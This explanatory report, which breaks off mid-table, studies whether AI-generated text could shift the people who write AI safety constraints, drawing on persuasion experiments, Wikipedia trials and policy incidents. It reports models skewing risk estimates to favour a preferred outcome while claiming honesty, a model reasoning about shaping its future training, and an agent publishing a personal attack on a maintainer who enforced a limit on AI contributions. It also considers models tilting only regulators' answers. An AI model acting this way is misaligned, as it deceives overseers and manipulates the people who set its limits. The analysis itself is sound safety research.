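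The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unaffected model would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. Claude models often revised their assumptions until the total crossed the threshold, while repeatedly writing in their reasoning that the estimate was honest. Gemini more often acknowledged the adjustment in its reasoning.

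For constraint authors, the nearest equivalent is a question that reveals what depends on the answer. Suppose an author tells a model that she will require human approval of every change to the grid controller if the estimated failure rate exceeds one in 1,000. A model that prefers one outcome could skew its estimate toward that outcome. This would be direct influence, and she could avoid it by leaving out the threshold. If an engineer asked the same question and published the answer, the influence would be ambient. Ordinary articles and summaries rarely come with a stated consequence like this.

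A model that thinks about longer-term consequences would be more worrying. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that a model from the developer Z.ai sometimes reasoned, without prompting, about how its current actions could shape future models through training. Højmark and Newman work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In their examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but they warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of training that rewarded high scores. It appeared in about one or two of every thousand runs of tests for whether the model would cheat or resist being shut down, according to an Apollo statement quoted in thezvi's *Misaligned!*.

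That is still far from shaping public text. Training acts on a model directly, whereas an article can affect a specification only through a chain of readers, often over years. A model would need a preference about the rule and some idea that its answer might reach the people writing the rule. It would also have to tilt many unrelated answers the same way, since one would hardly matter. Copies of the same model might manage this without communicating, because they would tend to reason alike.

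Even so, the average effect would be tiny at the rate Apollo observed. In the earlier example, where the community's average opinion was 0.4, the AI system's one-off bias was 0.04. If two answers in a thousand conveyed an opinion of 0.8 and the rest were neutral, the average shift would be 0.002 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.0008, a fiftieth of that bias. An unintended lean in every answer would matter far more. But the calculation assumes that the tilted answers are spread at random, and a model that could recognise a regulator's questions might tilt only those.

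## Experiments on whether such text changes what readers believe and experts write

A slant in AI-written text can reach a safety specification only if it changes what the text's readers believe or write. Researchers have tested AI-written text on thousands of members of the public in online surveys. The best evidence on experts comes from trials that did not involve AI. Researchers randomly chose which Wikipedia articles to publish or which mayors to invite to briefings, then measured what chemists, judges and officials wrote or did.

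### AI-written arguments for a policy

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three preregistered experiments on 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message, and rated the policy again. Some read an argument for the policy by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, OpenAI's models at the time, while a control group read something irrelevant, such as a history of skiing. The first two experiments also had a group that read an argument by a member of the public and a group that read an AI argument an earlier participant had picked from five.

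The table gives the extra rise in support, in points, compared with the control group.

| Policy | AI message | AI message picked by a person | Human message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 3.62 | 5.04 | 3.36 |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| One of four policies, such as a carbon tax | 3.15 | not tested | not tested |

The AI messages worked about as well as the human ones, and any differences could be due to chance. An AI-written page therefore seems no more persuasive than one by an ordinary person, at least with models this old. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites a large study that found a bigger effect, in which a single AI-written message moved policy attitudes by about six percentage points.

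These shifts allow a rough check of the grid example, where the specification's authors gave AI summaries a quarter of the weight. Suppose a reader starts at 60 and treats the message as the opinion of someone at 100. If her support rises by 3 points, she has moved 3 of the 40 points between them, which gives the message a weight of 7.5%. Four such messages would together get about 27% (1 − 0.925⁴), if each worked as well as the first and none of the effect faded. A weight of a quarter is therefore not absurd, but it would take more than one ordinary message. Bai and colleagues gave each person only one, so we can't tell from their results whether the shifts add up.

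The AI messages had more effect on people who already supported the policy. Each extra 10 points of initial support added about half a point to the shift. This analysis was exploratory, but if the result holds for a working group, AI-written arguments might shift members who already favour a looser rule more than those who oppose it.

Ambient text can't adapt to its reader, but that may not make it much less persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested tailoring messages to each reader and interacting with readers. Neither approach was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

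### Summaries above the search results

AI search summaries look more neutral than messages that openly argue for a policy, and engineers who need a quick figure are more likely to read them. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested such summaries on 2,004 American adults in April 2025, using four disputed health topics: raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food.

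Every participant saw a mock page with the same 12 results for their topic, in random order. Four results described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary written from those results by GPT-4o, which was instructed to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

On a six-point scale, the benefit summaries made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable and the harm summaries made them 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift was about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to roughly the 60th. The harm summaries also shifted views on related policies, such as restricting the sale of raw milk, by 0.34 points. The benefit summaries had no clear effect on policy views, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

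The summaries contained only what was already on the page, so the shift came from selection and emphasis. A grid summary that leaves out the two operators who reject a common measure would work the same way. But Xu and colleagues made their summaries deliberately one-sided, and an ordinary summary with a slight slant presumably has a smaller effect. The participants also couldn't open any of the results, and half of them finished the study in under five minutes. An engineer looking up a reliability figure could check the links, though the browsing data from Pew Research Center suggest that people rarely do.

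Familiarity with the topic gave only partial protection. The benefit summaries had more effect on people who said they were less familiar with the issue, but the harm summaries shifted both groups' attitudes about equally. This is weak evidence about real experts, because participants rated their own familiarity after seeing the page, and someone can read a lot about a topic such as raw milk without having a food scientist's expertise.

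Participants also found the harm summaries more useful. Constraint authors who react the same way might be less likely to question a summary that exaggerates a risk than one that plays it down, which would tend to make the rule stricter.

### Writing with a biased assistant

Experiments on writing tools study direct influence on the people who use them, but they are also relevant to constraint writers who never use such tools, because those writers may read papers by people who do. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text arguing for one side. Afterwards, everyone filled in a survey about social media, and 500 independent judges rated the opinions in the posts.

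In one experiment, an AI writing assistant shifted both the posts people wrote and their answers to a survey. People who used the assistant were about twice as likely to write in agreement with it as people who wrote alone, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

Much of the same team then tested the effect on more serious subjects. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) describes two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Both the essays and the writers' later survey answers again moved towards the AI system's position. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that this happened even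 to people who saw the suggestions but used none of them.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the AI suggestions changed people's opinions more than pre-written arguments did. This is the most direct comparison between an assistant and a finished text, and it suggests that constraint authors who only read AI-generated text are less affected than those who write with an assistant. In the model by Tsirtsis and colleagues, the AI system edits a person's text, but her opinion changes only when she reads what others have written. The co-writing experiments suggest that her opinion can also change while she writes. She may then repeat the new view in a meeting, in her own words.

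Some experiments measure direct influence by showing people an AI system's answer and letting them revise their own. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants switched to the AI system's opposing position in 21% of cases. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time. The system was biased, and working with it made people's own judgements more biased. Ambient influence should be weaker than this, since a constraint author reading a journal isn't looking at an AI system's verdict on the exact question she has just answered.

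### Whether people notice and how long the effect lasts

In the assault weapons experiment, Bai and colleagues asked participants who had most likely written the message. Some kind of human author was chosen by 94.4% of those who had read an AI message and 94.7% of those who had read a human one, so readers could not tell AI messages from human ones. However, they rated the AI messages' supposed authors as better informed and more logical. These answers date from the weeks around ChatGPT's release, and readers today are probably more suspicious.

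People who wrote with a biased assistant knew they were using AI, but most did not notice its bias. Three quarters of those in the later experiments called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News Explores. Mor Naaman, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the bias before and after they wrote, but "nothing helped".

A more specific warning did help in a different setting. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation in which ChatGPT tried to change their mind about an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had first told participants that its training data favoured the opposing political party. People may discount a source more readily when they think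 it is on the other side than when they hear only that it could be wrong. Constraint authors could use such a warning about a lobbyist's chatbot, but it would be hard to write one for a slight, unintended lean in a paper that doesn't mention AI.

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes. The longer follow-ups come mainly from studies of conversations. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* cites experiments in three countries where three-round dialogues changed voters' preferences and policy support, and part of the effect lasted for over a month. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) cites another study in which GPT-4 talked people out of conspiracy beliefs, and the change persisted for more than two months. GPT-4's task in that study was to correct mistakes, so some of the persistence may reflect the strength of the evidence.

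Even a brief influence can affect a specification. If an AI-generated summary shifts an engineer's view of tolerable risk for a week, and she drafts the risk limit that week, her number stays in the draft after she has forgotten the summary. If the draft goes to consultation, the effect on her opinion would have to last longer, since she would have to defend the number months later.

### Chemists and Wikipedia

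Scientists almost never cite Wikipedia, so citations can't show whether it influences them. *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (Thompson and Hanley, 2017) compared wording instead. The researchers paid doctoral students to write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover, published a random half in January 2015, and withheld the rest. They then checked whether later research papers used wording closer to the published articles than to the withheld ones.

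To compare two texts, they turned each into a list of word counts, u and v, with rarer words counting for more. The usual measure of similarity is:

similarity = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two texts is 0 if they have no words in common and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. If the only words counted are "catalyst" and "aldol", and one text uses them three and four times while the other uses them four and three times, the similarity is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, before any weighting for rarity.

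Chemistry papers and the new articles had an average similarity of about 11%. The researchers compared papers from the six months before publication with papers from a six-month period that began three months after it. Similarity to the withheld articles fell by 0.077 percentage points, because scientific vocabulary drifts over time. Similarity to the published articles rose by 0.041 points. The effect of publication is the difference between these changes:

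0.041 − (−0.077) ≈ 0.118 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.19. According to Thompson and Hanley's simulations, a shift of this size corresponds to changing about one in every 830 meaningful words, or four or five words in a typical paper. The shift was larger among the papers most similar to the articles. They roughly estimate that a single Wikipedia article altered about 400,000 words across 85,000 papers, assuming that other publishers' papers were affected like those they studied.

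The effect on any one paper is tiny, and where in the paper it appears matters for people who write safety constraints. The shift was about 0.11 points in introductions and results sections and 0.09 in conclusions, with no clear shift in abstracts or methods. A safety specification states exactly what to do, so it is closer to a methods section than to an introduction. But the estimate for methods was too imprecise to rule out a shift as large as the one in introductions. Many chemists would also have planned their experiments before the articles appeared, so the trial had little chance of detecting an effect on methods.

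The chemists' wording may have changed without their beliefs changing. A chemist who already accepted an idea may have borrowed a clearer phrasing or been reminded to mention it. The articles also contained neutral textbook material, so the trial can't show whether chemists would have absorbed a slant. It does show that an unofficial summary can affect the wording of expert writing, mostly without being cited.

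Thompson and Hanley divided the 50 journals into four groups by how often other papers cite them and found no significant difference in the effect, so high standards did not visibly reduce the influence. The influence was also not confined to scientists with poor access to journals. It was largest for papers from the richest countries, though the topics came from courses at leading universities in rich countries and may have suited those scientists best.

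Readership seems to matter more. The chemistry pages averaged more than 4,400 views a month each, while the 45 econometrics articles in a second trial averaged only about 100, and the average effect in that trial was too small to distinguish from zero. An article on certifying AI grid controllers might also get 100 views a month, but a large share of those views could come from the few people who write the rules.

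### Judges and case summaries

Judges write text that binds other people, so they are a closer match for constraint authors. Thompson and a different team ran an experiment on Irish judges. *Trial by Internet* (Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues, 2022) describes it for a legal audience, and *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the detailed statistics.

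Irish courts, like American and English ones, decide cases partly by following earlier decisions of higher courts. Before the experiment, Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on Irish cases. Law students and academics at Maynooth University wrote 154 more, each summarising a Supreme Court decision. The researchers had paired decisions from the same year and area of law that judges had cited about equally often. They published one randomly chosen article from each pair and withheld the other. Most of the published articles went up in May 2020, and the data end that December. The judges did not know about the experiment.

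A Wikipedia article about a decision raised citations to it by 0.12 a month, or 23% of the previous average. This overall result is uncertain, because chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.07 in the main analysis). The effect was much clearer in the High Court, which hears cases first, where citations rose by 0.13 a month, or 66% (p < 0.001). Citations barely changed in the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court.

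Thompson and colleagues suggest that workload explains the difference. The High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments and the appeal courts had one for every 26. Appeal judges may also know the Supreme Court's decisions better, so they would learn less from a summary.

The wording of the judgments also moved towards that of the published articles. The shift remained when the researchers removed quotations from the articles, which suggests that the judgments drew on the students' own analysis. The statistical support is modest, with p-values between 0.035 and 0.137.

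It is harder to say whether the summaries changed any judge's mind. Over four fifths of the extra High Court citations were neutral, meaning the judge mentioned the decision as background. Citations supporting the judge's conclusion rose by 0.017 a month, while citations of decisions the judge said did not apply barely rose. Thompson and colleagues take this as a sign that judges or their staff were looking for support while writing. If so, a summary may have helped justify a conclusion the judge had already reached.

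That evidence is weaker than it looks, because judges had cited these decisions in support about seven times as often as they had set them aside, even before the trial. If Wikipedia raised both kinds of citation by the same proportion, the increases would still differ by almost as much as the researchers observed. The trial tracked citations and wording, and didn't test whether any party won a case it would otherwise have lost.

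Some of Wikipedia's influence on judges may have come through lawyers. Each side gives the court a written argument, so a lawyer who used Wikipedia could pass on its choice of cases to a judge who never opened the site. The researchers could not obtain these documents, so they couldn't tell how much of the influence came through lawyers and how much came from judges' own reading. Consultation responses could similarly pass on AI-generated content to the people who write safety rules.

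### Mayors and research findings

Unlike the two Wikipedia trials, *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) measured beliefs, and it also checked what officials later did. The first experiment involved 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mainly mayors. Each estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their municipality. Some then learned the result of a real study and could revise their estimate.

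On average, the officials' new estimates fell between their old ones and the study's result, just as the authors' limit did in the grid example. Officials gave more weight to larger studies, but about the same weight to studies from rich and poor countries. They showed no clear tendency to dismiss findings that contradicted their views. About a quarter did not revise their estimates.

The second experiment is the best evidence that information can change a rule as well as an opinion. It covered the mayors of 1,818 municipalities at a convention. The researchers invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Fifteen to 24 months later, they asked municipal officials whether their municipality was sending such letters. Attending the session raised the probability that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage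 points, from 32% in the control group. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation itself raised adoption by about four points.

The mayors' beliefs had also changed, as had those of the tax officials who worked for them. This is a sign of ambient influence, since information given to one person changed what her colleagues thought.

The session may have worked partly by reminding mayors that tax compliance mattered, or by telling some of them that the letters existed. Hjort and colleagues found no increase in the use of financial incentives for paying taxes, another common policy, which counts against the first explanation. They also acknowledge that a recommendation without research might have worked as well. Reminder letters are cheap, and the mayors heard about them from a municipal association they trusted. A proposal to relax a safety limit would face more opposition,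 and an unsigned AI summary has no comparable reputation.

### From these readers to constraint authors

Expertise should weaken the influence on factual questions, where an author can check a claim. The experiments give less reason to think that knowledge protects authors in general, since chemists publishing in leading journals adopted as much of the new wording as others did.

High stakes alone don't seem to protect experts from this influence. High Court judgments matter greatly to the people involved, and professional norms discourage judges from relying on Wikipedia, yet the effect was largest there. Time and staff may offer more protection. The regulator's final decision on the British grid policy, which involved months of analysis and an outside expert, resembles an appeal court's work. An engineer with an afternoon to write a first draft is closer to a High Court judge with a long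 list of cases.

Drafting in a group protects against slanted material if only a few members have read it. Suppose the seven members of a working group would tolerate one serious dip every 12, 15, 18, 20, 22, 25 and 30 years respectively, and the group adopts the median, 20. AI summaries put normal practice at one every 10 years. If only the members at 12 and 15 read the summaries and move a quarter of the way towards 10, the group still chooses 20. If only the members at 22 and 25 do so, it chooses 19. If all seven do so, it chooses 17.5, which offers no protection because a single drafter starting at 20 would have moved just as far.

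Reviewers are better at catching errors than small shifts in judgement. They can look up a false failure rate and show that it is wrong. They can't do the same for a figure of one serious dip in 17.5 years, because it lies well within the range that reasonable engineers defend. A review panel might discuss the figure and leave it unchanged, even if the group would have chosen 20 years without the summaries.

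A text probably influences readers more when few other sources cover its subject. Both Wikipedia trials deliberately chose subjects that Wikipedia did not yet cover, and the same trial on a famous American case would probably have found a smaller effect. Specifications for AI systems often concern questions that have little accessible writing about them, and an AI system will produce a fluent summary of such a question as readily as of a well-studied one.

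Copied wording matters more in a specification than in the introduction to a chemistry paper, where a borrowed phrase doesn't change the experiment. A verifier enforces whatever number is in the specification, whether the authors believed in it or just copied it as a starting point and never returned to it. But a change in one author's beliefs may not change the clause, because she may fail to persuade her colleagues.

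A direct test would give groups of engineers the same sources with differently slanted AI summaries, ask each group to draft a clause, and compare the results. The difficulty is finding enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, a simple comparison needs about this many independent results on each side:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting an effect as large as the one Xu and colleagues found (d = 0.25) would require an n of about 250 in each of two conditions, or 500 engineers working alone. If each group drafts one clause, it would require 500 separate groups. The consultation on the British grid policy drew seven responses. AI-generated text could therefore have an influence of this size on a real specification process without anyone being able to detect it from that process alone.

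## Reported cases in AI policy and politics

In a few reported cases, AI-generated text reached people who write or enforce rules. None of these cases demonstrates that the text loosened or tightened an AI safety rule, but they give some idea of how influence happens outside a laboratory and which kinds of influence people notice.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

On 10 April 2026, the South African government published a draft national AI policy for public comment. The policy would have created an insurance fund for people harmed by AI and several watchdogs, including a dedicated commission, according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026). The news site News24 then reported that the draft cited academic articles that did not exist. An internal investigation confirmed this, and the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on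 26 April, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). In a letter described by iAfrica, the civil rights group Article One said that at least six of the draft's 67 references were invented.

Malatsi said publicly that the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. This would be careless direct use of AI. An ambient route is also possible, since a drafter can copy an invented reference from a published paper, but it is a less likely explanation for six invented references in one bibliography.

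The invented references don't show that AI shaped the policy itself. A drafter might have decided on the commission first and then asked a chatbot for sources to support it.

The draft had passed several reviews, including one by Cabinet. According to iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, Malatsi recalled giving "very, very robust" feedback on the substance from the first draft onwards, but his office accepted the bibliography without checking it. Reviewers who don't check the sources have to judge a claim by whether it fits what they already believe, and ambient influence could have shaped those beliefs too.

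Malatsi now argues that relying on AI in policy work is unethical only if people don't declare it. A disclosure rule would cover a drafter's own use of a chatbot, but she couldn't declare the AI use behind the papers she had read, because she usually wouldn't know about it.

In May, Malatsi appointed a panel of seven experts, chaired by the AI researcher Benjamin Rosman, to advise on the replacement. Its members sent advisory notes to a drafting team from several government departments. The team had until 30 November to give the minister a new draft, and Cabinet is due to consider it by March 2027, according to iAfrica's *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*. Public comment can begin only after that, at least 11 months later than the first time. The only known effect on the rules so far is this delay, and it is still unclear whether the new policy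 will be stricter or looser than the old one.

Other governments have had similar trouble. iAfrica lists a Trump administration report on children's health, reports by the consultancy Deloitte for governments in Australia and Canada, and two threat reports from the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Researchers found errors in 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of the European reports. This example may be the most relevant to constraint authors, since people who write security rules have good reason to read such reports. The Canadian case led to a new procurement rule that requires bidders for government contracts to disclose how they intend to use AI.

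### Chinese campaigns about American technology

South Africa's drafters apparently did not intend to mislead anyone, unlike the people behind two campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June 2026. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably from China, that the company had banned for covert political activity.

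The operators of the first group probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. Posing as Americans, they used ChatGPT to write short comments and draw comic strips arguing that data centres were raising household electricity bills. Some of the comics were about capacity auctions, in which grid operators pay for generating capacity to be available when demand is high. Fake accounts on X posted this material with links to real news stories.

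The second group produced comments and cartoons that criticised American tariffs and American attempts to dominate technology. OpenAI also linked the group to a network of accounts that falsely claimed someone had stolen their ChatGPT data.

Both campaigns were directed influence, but anyone who came across the posts would have experienced them as ambient influence. Neither campaign seems to have reached many people. OpenAI found no evidence that the data-centre campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. Most of the posts OpenAI found from the second campaign got little or no engagement, and it placed that campaign in Category One of the Breakout Scale, meaning activity on a single platform with no sign of spreading. OpenAI doesn't connect either campaign with any change in the rules.

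OpenAI needs data centres and was itself a target of the campaign, which would give it a reason to exaggerate the danger. That makes its finding of little effect more credible. Ben Nimmo, who leads its investigations, also told reporters that the debate existed before the campaign, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*. In one poll, 32% of Americans opposed data centres in their area.

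The campaigns show that someone thought AI infrastructure policy was worth influencing covertly, in this case towards more restriction. OpenAI could see the operators' activity only because they used its product. According to OpenAI, China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese models that operators run on their own computers, where OpenAI would have no record of the prompts.

### Comments to a Californian air regulator

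Public comments go directly to rule-makers, unlike social media posts, which reach them only by chance. In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, voted on rules, developed over nearly two years, to discourage gas-powered furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have imposed fees starting at $100 per gas furnace and $50 per gas water heater, and the agency estimated that they would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

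Before the vote, the board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. The agency usually gets only a few comments on an item. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign.

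Its cybersecurity team contacted a small number of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of all supposed senders who knew nothing about their message could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The low end would still mean about 3,000 such emails. The sample may not be random, though, because people asked about an email they never sent may be more or less likely to reply than others.

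The board rejected the rules seven to five, so they would have passed if two opponents had voted yes. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. However, board members had other reasons to vote no. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any penalty on gas appliances, and a court had struck down a gas ban in Berkeley. Klink claimed that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and many people at the meeting complained about the cost. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI. The reporters couldn't establish whether AI had written the letters, and CiviClick did not answer their questions. The headline's "swayed" is therefore stronger than the evidence. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that environmental and health groups have asked officials to investigate.

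If AI did write the emails, this was directed influence on people who may never have used an AI system. It also worked differently from the persuasive messages in the experiments, because a board member could ignore every argument in the emails and still conclude from their number that the public opposed the rules. This matters for safety specifications because Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to decide how much risk is acceptable, and fake comments would distort the evidence of what people think.

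A technical consultation is in some ways an easier target for fake responses. Ten invented responses would have outnumbered the seven real ones on the British grid policy. But staff can phone seven companies in a morning to check that they sent the responses, which is impossible with 20,000 members of the public.

### An AI agent and a software maintainer

A consultant ran the Californian campaign, but in February 2026 an AI agent apparently decided for itself to put public pressure on Scott Shambaugh, who had turned it down. As a volunteer maintainer, Shambaugh helps decide which changes go into matplotlib, a charting tool for the programming language Python that people download about 130 million times a month. The maintainers had been receiving many poor contributions from AI agents, so they required a human who understood the change to be involved in any new code.

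An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, which Shambaugh rejected under this policy. The agent then looked up his past contributions and personal information and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that the agent presented invented details as fact. He describes the attack as "ineffectual", and the agent later apologised.

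Although the stakes were low, this is the closest of the four cases to the problem of influence on people who write AI constraints. The policy requiring a human was a small constraint on AI systems, and the text attacked Shambaugh for helping to enforce it. This was directed influence, and an AI system seems to have chosen the target.

It is uncertain how far the agent acted alone. Its operator later came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment, according to a post by Shambaugh that Longterm Wiki reproduces. The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* cautions that people overhype such agents, and reports that a social network supposedly for AI agents contained a lot of human activity passed off as theirs.

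The post may have had more effect on bystanders than on Shambaugh. About a quarter of the people who commented on the affair sided with the agent, according to The Decoder. Shambaugh worried that if a future employer asked a chatbot about him, the chatbot might find the post and repeat its accusations.

Within days, the technology site Ars Technica covered the incident in an article that attributed invented quotations to Shambaugh. It later admitted that AI had fabricated them. Shambaugh guesses that the writers asked a chatbot to fetch quotes from his blog, which blocks AI systems, and that it made up plausible ones instead. Nobody seems to have intended this, and readers had little reason to doubt a news site they trusted. The article is a more typical example of ambient influence than the attack itself, because constraint authors read the news regularly but will seldom be the subject of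 hostile blog posts.

### The 2024 elections

The best evidence that AI-produced text has little effect comes from elections. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that AI did not disrupt the 2024 elections, though many commentators had expected it to. In India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated content. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation in the British general election. Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers examined on its platforms.

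Simon and Altay give several reasons. The first is that a message has to reach people before it can persuade them. Voters already receive far more political material than they can read, and AI doesn't give them more time to read it, even though it makes text easier to write.

Voters' opinions are also stable. Party loyalty often forms early in life and shapes how people interpret new information. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. In another study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 online advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

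Most people rely on a few news sources they trust, and politicians and established media have much more influence than anonymous accounts. People can also spread falsehoods without AI, for example by taking a photograph out of context.

This evidence is now two years old. In June 2026, the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* predicted that AI-made attack ads would play a significant role in that year's American midterms. But Simon and Altay's reasons would still apply, because they concern voters more than technology.

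### Voters and constraint authors

Those reasons apply only partly to a small expert group. Its members are easier to reach because they read about the subject for their job. An engineer who has to define "infrequent" will look for material on frequency dips, and there isn't much of it. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have a stronger effect where few other messages circulate.

Constraint authors probably also have weaker prior opinions on the exact question. Someone who has voted for the same party for 30 years won't change sides because of a cartoon, but few people feel that loyal to a limit of one serious dip every 20 years.

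Simon and Altay reason that misleading AI content from obscure sources can't do much harm while reputable outlets use AI responsibly. But for experts, trust in reputable sources may even increase the influence of AI-written content. The reputable outlets they rely on are journals, and most papers in at least one large field now show signs of AI help. Readers can't discount an AI-written argument as machine output if it appears under a colleague's name.

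A group is not easier to swing just because it is small. Suppose AI text changes the vote of one person in 20, always in the same direction. In a two-candidate election, that would shift the margin by ten percentage points, enough to reverse many results. On a panel of seven, it would have only a 30% chance of changing even one vote (1 − 0.95⁷).

The difference is greater when the group has to choose a number. A small shift in opinion doesn't change who wins most elections, but if the whole group shares the shift, it directly changes the numerical limit they set.

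Simon and Altay also argue that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, it would have left clearer traces, such as gaps between polls and results. They add that the evidence does not exclude subtler influence. Nobody polls the people who write a specification before and after they do their reading, so even a large influence on them could go unnoticed.

The reported cases have the same weakness. Each came to light because of something unusual, such as a reference that didn't exist, an account on a monitored service, a sender who denied writing an email, or a post that named its target. An accurate paper that leaves out two inconvenient grid operators has no such feature. If N cases of influence happen and each has an independent probability d of coming to light, the chance that nobody reports any of them is:

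(1 − d)ᴺ

If there were ten blatant cases, each with a 50% chance of discovery, the chance of hearing about none would be about 0.1%. If there were 50 subtle cases, each with a 1% chance, it would be about 61%. The lack of reported cases is therefore fairly good evidence against frequent, clumsy attempts to influence constraint authors, but almost none against a subtle bias in what they read.

Case reports can also overstate AI's influence, because journalists prefer stories in which AI changed a decision and no case has a control group. The Wikipedia experiments compared published articles with withheld ones, but nobody can rerun the Californian vote without the emails to see whether the result would change.

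### Influence by the AI industry

Companies influenced regulators long before AI could write, so the AI industry's lobbying is a useful comparison. For *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulation to serve its private interests over the public's. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that puts too much emphasis on some goals.

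The table shows how many of the 17 interviews mentioned each of the most common channels of influence.

| Channel | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

These are experts' impressions, so they can't show how much any rule changed. Still, they are more evidence than anyone has for ambient AI influence, and the industry has money, access to officials and clear goals, which an unintended bias in AI text lacks. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies now spending money on politics to influence AI rules, according to Semafor's *Debatable*. For people who write AI safety constraints today, company lobbyists are probably a greater source of bias than AI-written summaries.

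Regulatory capture and ambient influence can reinforce each other, because academic and media capture also work through what people read. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) maps how large AI companies influence regulation. "Narrative capture" was among the most common methods, often through the claim that regulation stifles innovation, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Nizza's small audit found the same concern in chatbots' answers about the European AI law. It could have come from independent economists as easily as from lobbyists. If it came from lobbyists, someone writing safety constraints who refused to meet them could still read their argument in a search summary that names no company.

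Interviews like those by Wei and colleagues could be an easy way to start studying the people who write constraints. Researchers could ask members of a working group where each number in a draft came from, then trace those sources. This would find copied figures and untested assumptions, including some that the members had never connected with AI. It would be less effective at finding a general change in what they considered reasonable, because people often can't remember where such an impression came from.

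## What isolating the authors can and cannot keep out

One precaution is to keep constraint authors away from AI while they write. An isolation regime is a set of rules for doing this. It can limit which tools they use, what they read and whom they talk to. Nobody has tested such a regime on constraint authors, so the table shows only what each measure should do if everyone follows it.

| Measure | Author's own use of AI | AI-assisted text she reads while drafting | Colleagues' opinions | Earlier reading |
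|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use of the system under test | Partly closed | Open | Open | Open |
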